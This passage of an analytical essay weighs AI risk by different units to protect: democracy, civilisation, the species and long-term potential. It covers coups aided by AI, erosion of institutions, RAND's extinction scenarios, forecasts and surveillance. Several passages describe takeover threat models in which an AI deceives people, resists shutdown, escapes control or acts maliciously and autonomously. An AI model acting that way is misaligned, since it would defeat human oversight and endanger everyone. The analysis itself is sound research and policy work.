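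Paying everyone an income from AI profits would relieve poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could make the political problem worse. The state can threaten to stop the payments, and people who live on them have no taxes to withhold in return. Likewise, a government that can protect people from manipulative AI content also has power over what they read.

Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it began finding large amounts of oil in 1969, and in 2025 it had one of the three highest scores on V-Dem's index. Oil money apparently doesn't have to ruin institutions that were already strong. Norway is a limited test, however, because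 its government still taxes wages heavily and needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army.

Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as passive while they lose control of their society. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later destroyed threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the European Union regulates work and technology more closely than the United States, and China controls AI for its own reasons.

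Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in the forecast, but whether it succeeds depends heavily on timing. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. The machine-breakers had much less, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on anyone. The objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, and also a reason for people to act while their refusal still costs somebody money.

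Resistance could itself endanger democracy. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry opposing a bloc that the industry has pushed aside, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. If a government suspended elections to end such a conflict, that would meet the loss criterion regardless of what its AI systems could do.

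### Erosion from within

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) is about the damage AI does through ordinary use. Hartzog and Silbey use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and expectations that guide a field such as law or medicine, rather than organisations such as courts and hospitals. For example, a newspaper can survive as an organisation even if its staff stop caring whether their stories are true.

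They think AI weakens institutions in three ways, which a public benefits office can illustrate. One is the loss of expertise. At first, experienced caseworkers use AI to assess claims, and they correct its mistakes. The office then hires fewer juniors because the software does their work, so nobody learns the job well enough to replace the experienced staff.

The second kind of damage is to decision-making. A caseworker who thinks a rule is cruel can say so at a meeting, and her manager may have to defend it. Once a developer has built the rule into the software, a claimant may learn only that the office has rejected her claim, and no one has an occasion to object. Finally, staff who ask a chatbot instead of one another get less practice at arguing with colleagues and reaching a shared view. Hartzog and Silbey hold that institutions need this kind of disagreement to notice their errors and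 adapt.

They cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported thinking less critically when they used generative AI. That supports the point about expertise, but it concerns individuals' descriptions of their own effort, which is quite different from the decline of a profession. They also cite the Dutch benefits scandal, in which an automated system helped officials falsely accuse about 30,000 parents of fraud. This is much better evidence of what happens when officials defer to a machine, and it is also evidence that institutions can recover, because journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

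One of their premises, that AI "can only look backwards", is already out of date, but the argument about expertise doesn't depend on it. If AI systems make new discoveries, hospitals and universities have even more reason to stop training people who could check them.

The best reply comes from Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with, since they describe courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, and many of them already worked badly. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all, so AI may make the rule of law more real for her.

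In Jotwell, Paul Horwitz accepts the force of the question but thinks it partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are writing about how people commit themselves to institutions as well as what institutions deliver. He adds that this commitment was failing before AI, which he calls an accelerant "poured over a house that's already on fire". Perlman wants an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but Horwitz suggests that Hartzog and Silbey's position makes more sense as a case for precaution against an irreversible loss.

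The phrase "death sentence" goes well beyond the evidence. The milder claim, that some uses of AI remove the people and the arguments an institution needs to correct itself, is plausible and fairly easy to test. A ministry could ask experienced officials to review a random sample of automated decisions each year, then check whether newer staff can still find the mistakes.

### Losses that other analyses miss

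A country can lose its democratic institutions without a death or a foreign enemy. Suppose a president uses loyal AI systems to ignore the courts and cancel elections, and then governs competently. The company that supplied the systems gains a large customer, the state keeps its borders and may have a stronger army, and the human population stays the same size. An analyst who chose to protect the company, the state or the population could therefore record no harm, or even a gain.

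Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of gradual disempowerment at which the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, while citizens lose their influence over all of it. They think the process could end in extinction, so an analyst focused on protecting the species might eventually notice it, but by then people would have little power left to stop it.

A government that wants to detect such losses has to list democratic institutions among the things it protects, as Norway does when it scores harm to democratic values. Even then, the government's emphasis can shift. Engen (2025), in *Societal Safety and Security in Norway*, compared four official documents from 2021 to 2025 and found that the latest, a government paper on preparing for crises and war, pointed towards a more militarised approach. He warns that treating too many issues as security threats can damage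 democratic accountability. In the running case, a parliament that waived its oversight to speed up the national programme would give up part of what this analyst wants to protect.

### Preferred policies

An analyst who protects democratic institutions has reason to favour the following:

- *Checks on who commands AI systems.* Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to help with a coup and military systems that follow the law. Several people should have to approve any change to how a powerful model behaves, so that no single executive or official can redirect it.
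- *Transparency.* Developers would disclose what their most capable models can do and how they use them internally, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Government departments would publish which decisions they have automated.
- *Dispersed access.* The armed forces would buy from more than one supplier. The legislature, the courts and public auditors would have models about as capable as those the executive uses, since a committee with a weak model can't easily check a ministry with a strong one.
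- *Work that people keep.* Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors.

Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. So they want international coordination and faster, more representative ways for citizens to make decisions together.

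Protecting institutions can include changing them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the laws, habits and organisations that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, take the first seriously but not the second. Defenders of the status quo do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the neglected quadrant, taking both seriously.

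Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, institutions keep society stable in the meantime and need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Technological optimists tend to ignore this constraint, while defenders of existing institutions tend to point it out without proposing changes. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster and still protect patients.

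This answers Perlman's question about the baseline better than defending every existing procedure would. A court that takes four years to hear a case is a poor check on a government, and AI could help to shorten the wait. But some delays are themselves checks, such as the hour a police officer loses persuading a judge to allow a house search, which protects the householder. Before automating a step, reformers should find out whether anyone there can refuse. If so, they should preserve that person's power to refuse, even if they remove the rest of the delay.

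Their emphasis on slow social change is also less reassuring about coups than about jobs. A new technology may take decades to spread through hospitals and schools, but a small group that controlled the army's AI would not need to wait for that.

### Dispersing power and restricting capabilities

Some capabilities are too dangerous to spread widely. If a model can help people make a pathogen, releasing it to everyone prevents a monopoly but also helps anybody who wants to start an epidemic. Keeping it in one government laboratory reduces that danger but gives whoever controls the laboratory a capability that nobody else has. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world argument supports strict control where an invention could let small groups destroy civilisation, but a would-be dictator would seek much the same controls.

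Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on restricting access or making models safe. How well this works depends on the danger. Defenders who have the same model as attackers can find and repair flaws in their software first. Wide access to AI may speed up vaccine design against a new pathogen, but factories still have to make the vaccine and people still have to receive it while the disease spreads.

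For the most dangerous systems, a government can disperse control without dispersing copies. Suppose there is one well-guarded copy, and any use of it needs the approval of three out of five bodies, such as the executive, a legislative committee, a court, an independent auditor and an opposition party. If each has a 10% chance of joining an unlawful plot, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is

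10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With a single keyholder, the risk would be 10%. The arrangement need not block lawful use, because if each keyholder wrongly refuses 10% of the time, legitimate requests also fail only about 0.9% of the time. But the calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently. If the president appoints all five, they may act as one, and the risk rises back towards 10%.

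This suggests releasing some capabilities more widely than others. A model that helps citizens read a budget, appeal against a decision or investigate a minister should be available to as many people as possible. A model that can design biological weapons should exist in few copies, with several parties sharing control of access. Hacking ability is a harder case. Small firms need it to protect themselves, and a monopoly on it would help a government spy on its opponents, but criminals can use it too. Releasing such a model to defenders first, for a fixed period, reduces the damage without making the monopoly permanent. Someone outside the government and the company should set the period, as both could have reasons to extend it.

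### The ranking in the running case

If the criterion is citizens' lawful power to remove the government and change its policies, seizure is a total loss. Loss of control is too, because it leaves no citizens. The harm from coercion depends on how much the rival dictates. During the Cold War, Finland deferred to the Soviet Union in foreign policy but kept competitive elections and largely governed itself at home. A rival with superhuman AI might demand so much more that coercion would be as bad for democracy as a seizure.

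Measuring harm only by damage to democratic institutions makes a seizure of power and a loss of control equally bad. This is hard to accept, because it treats a dictatorship as being as bad as the death of everyone. Almost anyone who cares about democracy also cares about the people in it, so an analyst should use this unit alongside a count of lives.

Even with the tie, the ranking changes the choice of policy. Suppose that, compared with the verified limit, the fast national programme lowers the probability of coercion by a, raises that of loss of control by b and raises that of seizure by c. Let k be the share of democratic self-government that coercion would destroy. The programme then protects democratic institutions better only if

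k × a > b + c

In an invented example, a is 10 percentage points, b is 4 and c is 5. An official who protects sovereignty leaves out c and counts coercion in full, so he compares 10 with 4 and chooses the programme. An analyst who protects democracy includes c and scales a by the share of self-government that coercion would destroy. If that share is half, she compares 5 with 9 and chooses the limit. If coercion would destroy all of it, she compares 10 with 9 and narrowly prefers the programme.

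She would want the domestic policies as well as the limit, because AI below the agreed level could still replace officials and weaken the professions. Those policies also affect her view of the programme. If divided command, several suppliers and close parliamentary oversight cut c from 5 points to 1, the two options are equal when coercion would destroy half of self-government. The waiver of oversight that the programme's supporters want would raise c again.

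## Taking humanity as the unit: species, civilisation or long-term potential

People who say that AI threatens humanity may want to protect any of three things. The first is the human species, which is lost only at extinction. The second is civilisation, the worldwide system of farming, industry, trade, knowledge and government that keeps eight billion people alive. In a civilisational collapse, some people survive, but population, production and social organisation suffer large and lasting losses. The third is humanity's long-term potential, everything that people and their descendants could still achieve. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of this potential.

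In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He considered the difference between the two wars much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Today the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. An analyst who chose to protect the species would record no loss, while one who chose civilisation would record an almost total loss. An analyst who chose humanity's potential would first have to ask whether the survivors could rebuild.

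Each unit also needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over civilisation's course and every realistic way of getting it back. They point out that people live in many places and conditions and can adapt, so an argument that AI could wreck the world economy falls far short of showing that it could kill everyone.

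### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal because it destroys a people. An existential risk is global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, although terminal for the groups it persecuted. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

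Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified that the extinction must be premature and the lost future a desirable one. He also described four ways for things to go wrong, based on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of production and control over nature close to the highest possible:

- Human extinction before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach maturity. A collapse might be final, or a stable world government might block new technology for good.
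- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but wastes it. For example, machines without any conscious experience might replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

Only the first class requires everyone to die. A peaceful and comfortable world that never advanced much beyond today's technology would count as an existential catastrophe, though many of its inhabitants might not see it as one. Bostrom accepts that the last two classes depend on a judgement about which futures are good.

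His estimate of the stakes starts with a billion more years on Earth, a billion people alive at any time and lives of about a hundred years:

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ lives on average. The figure would be far larger if people settled other planets or ran minds on computers. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting for humankind as a whole should generally maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He offers this as a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends.

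The arithmetic is sound if future people count, but it is dangerous to use for small changes in risk. Nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ or be confident of its direction. A conference on engineered pandemics, for example, might help prevent one or might give someone the idea of causing one. The argument is more useful when a policy could plausibly shift the risk by a percentage point or more.

### Losing expected value

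Bostrom's definitions require a permanent loss, which is a problem when nobody knows whether a loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent after all. If it doesn't count, the definitions leave out the kind of event that people concerned about the future want to prevent.

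They propose to call an event an existential catastrophe if it causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the regime is worth 5. If people have a 10% chance of escaping, the expected value after the takeover is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

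The takeover has destroyed more than 85% of the value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the regime then makes escape impossible, the value falls from 14.5 to 5, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the value rises to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

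With a 90% chance of escape, the loss from the takeover would be only 9.5 units, which most people would probably not call a large fraction. The definition sets no threshold. It also applies to single events, so it can miss a gradual decline. If each of a hundred laws that hand decisions to AI removes 2% of the remaining value, none looks catastrophic, but together they leave only about 13%. An analyst worried about gradual disempowerment should therefore apply the test to the whole series of laws.

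### The vulnerable world

An analyst who wants to measure the collapse of civilisation has to choose thresholds. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines "civilisational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world production that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. By comparison with the production threshold, world production fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression.

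This is still a low threshold for a collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, yet kingdoms, universities and the Church survived. Bostrom chose it to mark when a danger is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He thinks people who distrust government surveillance would still accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

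Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear weapon. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. If one person in a million would destroy a city even if it meant dying, the world today has 8,000 such people.

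Persuading half of all would-be attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Depending on the weapon, it might take anywhere from one attacker to a million to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each of the six powers of ten in that range, halving the number of attackers shifts it by only log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 powers of ten, or 5% of the range. Bostrom likewise suggests that this would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

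Other black balls could cause devastation even if nobody wanted it. A weapon might favour striking first so strongly that rival states attack out of fear of each other, or a profitable activity might do slow damage that no single company has a reason to stop. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

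The choice of unit affects how alarming a technology appears. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, cities would be ruined and billions might die, but some people would survive in remote places. An analyst concerned only with the survival of the species could regard that world as safe.

### Civilisation and civilisations

Politicians who promise to defend "civilisation" often mean one civilisation, such as the West. A single civilisation is a different unit from the worldwide system and can end while that system goes on. After the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, many of its towns shrank or emptied, but Constantinople and the cities of China carried on. Bostrom observes that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed civilisations. The ships and weapons that carried Europeans overseas might count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.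 Some of these losses would barely change the figures for world population and production.

An analyst who chooses to protect the West needs a criterion for its end, probably a cultural or political one, such as the disappearance of self-governing countries that share its legal and religious traditions. An analyst who chooses to protect civilisation worldwide will look at food, electricity, medicine and the ability to repair the machines that supply them. A race for superhuman AI could help the West by keeping a rival from dominating it, yet endanger civilisation worldwide.

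The following outcomes show how far the criteria for the worldwide units can diverge.

| Outcome | Species | Civilisation | Long-term potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 20% of people, and the economy recovers in fifteen years | Survives | Devastated but not lost | Hardly affected |
| A war kills 99%, and the survivors rebuild within a few thousand years | Survives | Lost, then restored | Mostly intact |
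| The same war, but nobody ever rebuilds | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| A permanent world dictatorship keeps everyone fed | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost |
| Everyone dies, and conscious machines flourish | Lost | Lost, unless machines can continue it | Disputed |

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer led the work on RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not a collapse of society, and asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

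RAND first looked at nuclear war. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

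Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but it would have difficulty reaching communities that had cut themselves off. An AI system would have to find and kill those people after the power stations and data centres it relied on had lost their human staff. The team says it cannot rule this out.

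The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report considers this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it found AI's role unclear. Somebody would have to build the factories and hide their purpose from every government.

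In each case, the AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control over physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without people. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all of these, perhaps unintentionally. The report adds that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

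The finding on nuclear war is good evidence, but "no plausible way" is not a probability of zero. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that when an analysis finds a tiny risk, most of the remaining risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. If RAND's reasoning about nuclear winter has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and a full nuclear war would have a 10% chance of killing everyone in that case, then the risk of extinction from such a war is at least

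0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

For a loss of this size, half a percentage point matters.

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) raises a more basic objection to the loss criterion in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. If an AI system gained control in this way and aimed to cause extinction, it could do so over any length of time and could order some people to kill others.

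One reader replied that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied ways to kill everyone. That is true, but the Observatory still has a point about extinction, because each of RAND's scenarios would be easier to carry out for a system that already ruled the world. The Observatory's historical example also has a limit. The Netherlands regained its freedom after five years because other countries were still fighting. Whether a worldwide loss of control would be permanent depends on whether anyone remained outside it or could resist from within.

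Vermeer rejects halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The study alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't give a probability of extinction or weigh that risk against the benefits.

### Forecasts by severity

The best-known attempt to put probabilities on these outcomes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It asked both specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about dangers including nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI. A catastrophe here meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100:

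| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was six times as high. So the groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone than about whether one would happen. A government protecting civilisation would have faced a substantial risk on either forecast, while the choice of forecaster would have mattered much more to a government protecting only the species.

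These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT. Newer forecasts are less precise about severity. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of a very bad long-run outcome was 5%. But the question combined human extinction with a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% applies to each.

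This year's public warnings mostly come from individuals, such as the Anthropic researcher who put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that such numbers are a "gut feeling". It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously, so this finding may not hold for long. None of this provides an up-to-date version of the tournament's separate estimates. A government that wants one should ask its forecasters separate questions about mass death, extinction and permanent loss of control.

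### Different policies for each unit

A refuge for 10,000 people could prevent human extinction if a pathogen killed everyone outside, but it would not noticeably reduce the death toll of a disaster that killed 15% of the world's population. A reader commenting on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggested that this may be why the paper doesn't discuss bunkers from which survivors could rebuild society. Such bunkers matter only in disasters that come close to extinction, and the paper's threshold is far lower.

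Protecting civilisation requires looking after far more people than a bunker can hold. Governments can store food, seed, medicines and spare transformers, keep manual controls for power and water, and print the instructions for making fertiliser in case the computers fail. To make particular disasters less likely, Bostrom also suggests having laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own synthesis machines, and running background checks on staff in certain laboratories. He would speed up protective technologies, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks, and slow down those that make mass killing easier.

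To protect the species, governments have to stop the few events that could kill the last survivors. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest warming gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety. Reducing nuclear weapons would do more for civilisation than for the species, because he finds that a nuclear war would leave survivors. Refuges would also help if they are isolated enough to escape a pandemic, though they are less reliable against a hostile AI system that could look for them.

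Protecting long-term potential means avoiding bad outcomes that nobody can reverse, even if nobody dies. Bostrom argues that people may be badly wrong about what a good future is, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to change course. In practice, a government might refuse to give an AI system any power that people could not take back, and require parliament to renew emergency controls every few years. It should also be wary of a world constitution that nobody could amend, however good it looked at the time.

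These aims can conflict. Stored food and a bunker help people survive a plague or a dictatorship, but they don't help anyone end the dictatorship. A government that concentrates power to prevent devastation may make a permanent bad outcome more likely.

### Whether successors would count

An analyst also has to decide whether humanity could continue without human beings. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks it is a mistake to focus on the disappearance of the species as such. All species end eventually, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. Bostrom also sees no reason to suppose that the biological definition of a species matches what people have reason to value. He thinks it might be an improvement if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us, and that permanently preventing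 such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

If slow biological change is acceptable, it is hard to explain why a change of material must be fatal. Suppose people replaced failing parts of their brains with electronics over several generations, and each generation raised the next, taught it history and argued with it about politics. No year would stand out as the year humanity died. Someone who thinks it did die has to identify the fatal step or explain how the whole series could be fatal without one.

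The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, makes the best argument for the other side. He regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for a better society, science, the arts, particular cultural traditions and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Continuity with the past matters to this project the way the shape of a whole life matters to a person. Machines that killed everyone and then lived happily would end the project, even if there were more happy lives than before.

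This makes how successors arrive more important than what they are made of. The electronic grandchildren would probably qualify, while the machines that killed their makers would not. Adams's view is vaguer about cases in between. A medieval monk might not have recognised a secular, industrial society as a continuation of his project, but most people today are glad that it replaced his. It is also unclear how much of a tradition successors would have to keep.

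Both sides should worry about whether artificial successors would be conscious. Machines that wrote symphonies and discussed philosophy might still feel nothing, and nobody has a reliable way to check. If they did feel nothing, replacing people with them would lose nearly everything that either side values. Waiting would lose little by comparison, at least on Bostrom's figures, since he calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available. So even someone who would welcome artificial successors has good reason not to hurry.

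Even if the machines count as successors, the deaths of eight billion people remain a separate loss.

### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to how researchers have made humanity the unit to protect. They were responding to Nathan Sears, who had proposed a security policy for humanity's survival. They argue that describing everyone as one vulnerable population obscures who creates extreme dangers and who is exposed to them. Colonisers also used the idea of humanity to exclude people, grouping those they called savages with nature. Hobson and Corry fear that a powerful minority could now pursue its own interests in humanity's name, as "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

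They also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and close, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, such as a published method for altering a virus. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but conditions for possible harm exist everywhere and never go away, so security measures could spread into ordinary life with no obvious stopping point. The idea of security also developed around sovereign states, so applying it to the planet may assume something like a world state without anyone having argued for one.

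Extinction is the easiest criterion to defend against the first objection, because it treats everyone alike and we can assume that people don't want to be killed. Long-term potential is much more open to the objection, because somebody has to decide which developments are desirable. A Silicon Valley investor and a Bolivian farmer may have very different views on settling other planets, and probably neither has been consulted.

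But even a fair criterion can lead to unfair policies. A worldwide limit on AI might protect everyone from extinction and also preserve the advantage of countries that already have the best models. An analyst can meet part of this objection by listing who bears the burden of each measure, who enforces it and who may appeal. Tying every exceptional measure to a named danger and an end date would partly answer Hobson and Corry's point about risks and threats, because people could no longer invoke "humanity" to justify whatever measure they liked.

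### Surveillance in the vulnerable world

Much of this criticism concerns one passage in the vulnerable world paper. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world production. He argues that something like this might be the only defence against a weapon anyone could make at home.

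Hobson and Corry call the paper the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security can lead. They cite *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which calls on researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional measures. A simple calculation supports the concern. If 8,000 people in the world would use such a weapon, and the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, officers would have to deal with 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each real plotter. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up innocent people in that proportion.

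His defenders can reply that he doesn't recommend the Panopticon in the paper. He says that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress, and he leaves the overall judgement open. He also suggests safeguards, such as a system that works only if several independent parties consent, and concludes by recommending narrower measures first, especially in biotechnology.

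This reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Bostrom says almost nothing about how likely the downsides are, and he argues that governments might need to build the system in advance because a new weapon could leave them only hours or days to react. The system would then exist even if the weapon never did. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. If that worked even roughly, governments could monitor a few kinds of laboratory instead of everyone's home.

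Bostrom's own earlier definition of existential catastrophe gives another reason for caution, because it includes a permanent world tyranny but probably not a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, since the survivors could recover. Suppose the Panopticon lowered the chance of such a disaster by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 2 percentage points. An analyst using the 15% threshold might well accept it, but one protecting long-term potential would reject it if the tyranny would destroy most of humanity's future value and the disaster would destroy less than a tenth as much.

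### The ranking in the running case

In the earlier example, the fast national programme lowered the probability of coercion by 10 percentage points compared with the verified limit, but raised the probability of loss of control by 4 points and of seizure by 5. An analyst who protects the species ignores coercion and seizure, since people survive both, and counts only the 4-point increase for loss of control. That analyst chooses the limit, and would do so even if the programme were certain to prevent coercion.

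For civilisation worldwide, the three scenarios rank nearly the same, but war becomes important. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a crash programme could provoke sabotage, which could escalate into nuclear war. By RAND's reasoning, such a war would not cause extinction, but it could cause a collapse. If the programme adds 3 points to the chance of nuclear war, its disadvantage grows from 4 points to 7. Enforcing the limit could also provoke a war, so the analyst should use the difference in war risk between the two policies.

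Someone who protects the West may reach the opposite conclusion. If the rival is outside the West and coercion would end the West's independence, the programme gains 10 points and loses 7. But if self-government is part of what makes the West worth protecting, a seizure at home counts too, and the loss rises to 12.

For long-term potential, much depends on how lasting and how widespread each bad outcome would be. Let x be the share of humanity's future value that coercion would destroy on average, and y the share that seizure would destroy. Leaving war aside, and assuming that loss of control destroys all of it, the programme is better only if

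x × 10 > 4 + y × 5

If both shares are a half, the limit loses 5 points and the programme loses 6.5, so the limit is better. If the rival's rule would spread across the world and destroy 80%, while a domestic dictatorship would destroy only 30%, the limit loses 8 points and the programme loses 5.5, so the programme is better. Both percentages are guesses about how hypothetical regimes would behave for thousands of years, so nobody should trust this result much. An analyst who expects valuable machine successors would also count loss of control at less than its full 4 points, but would discount only the loss of the future, not the deaths.

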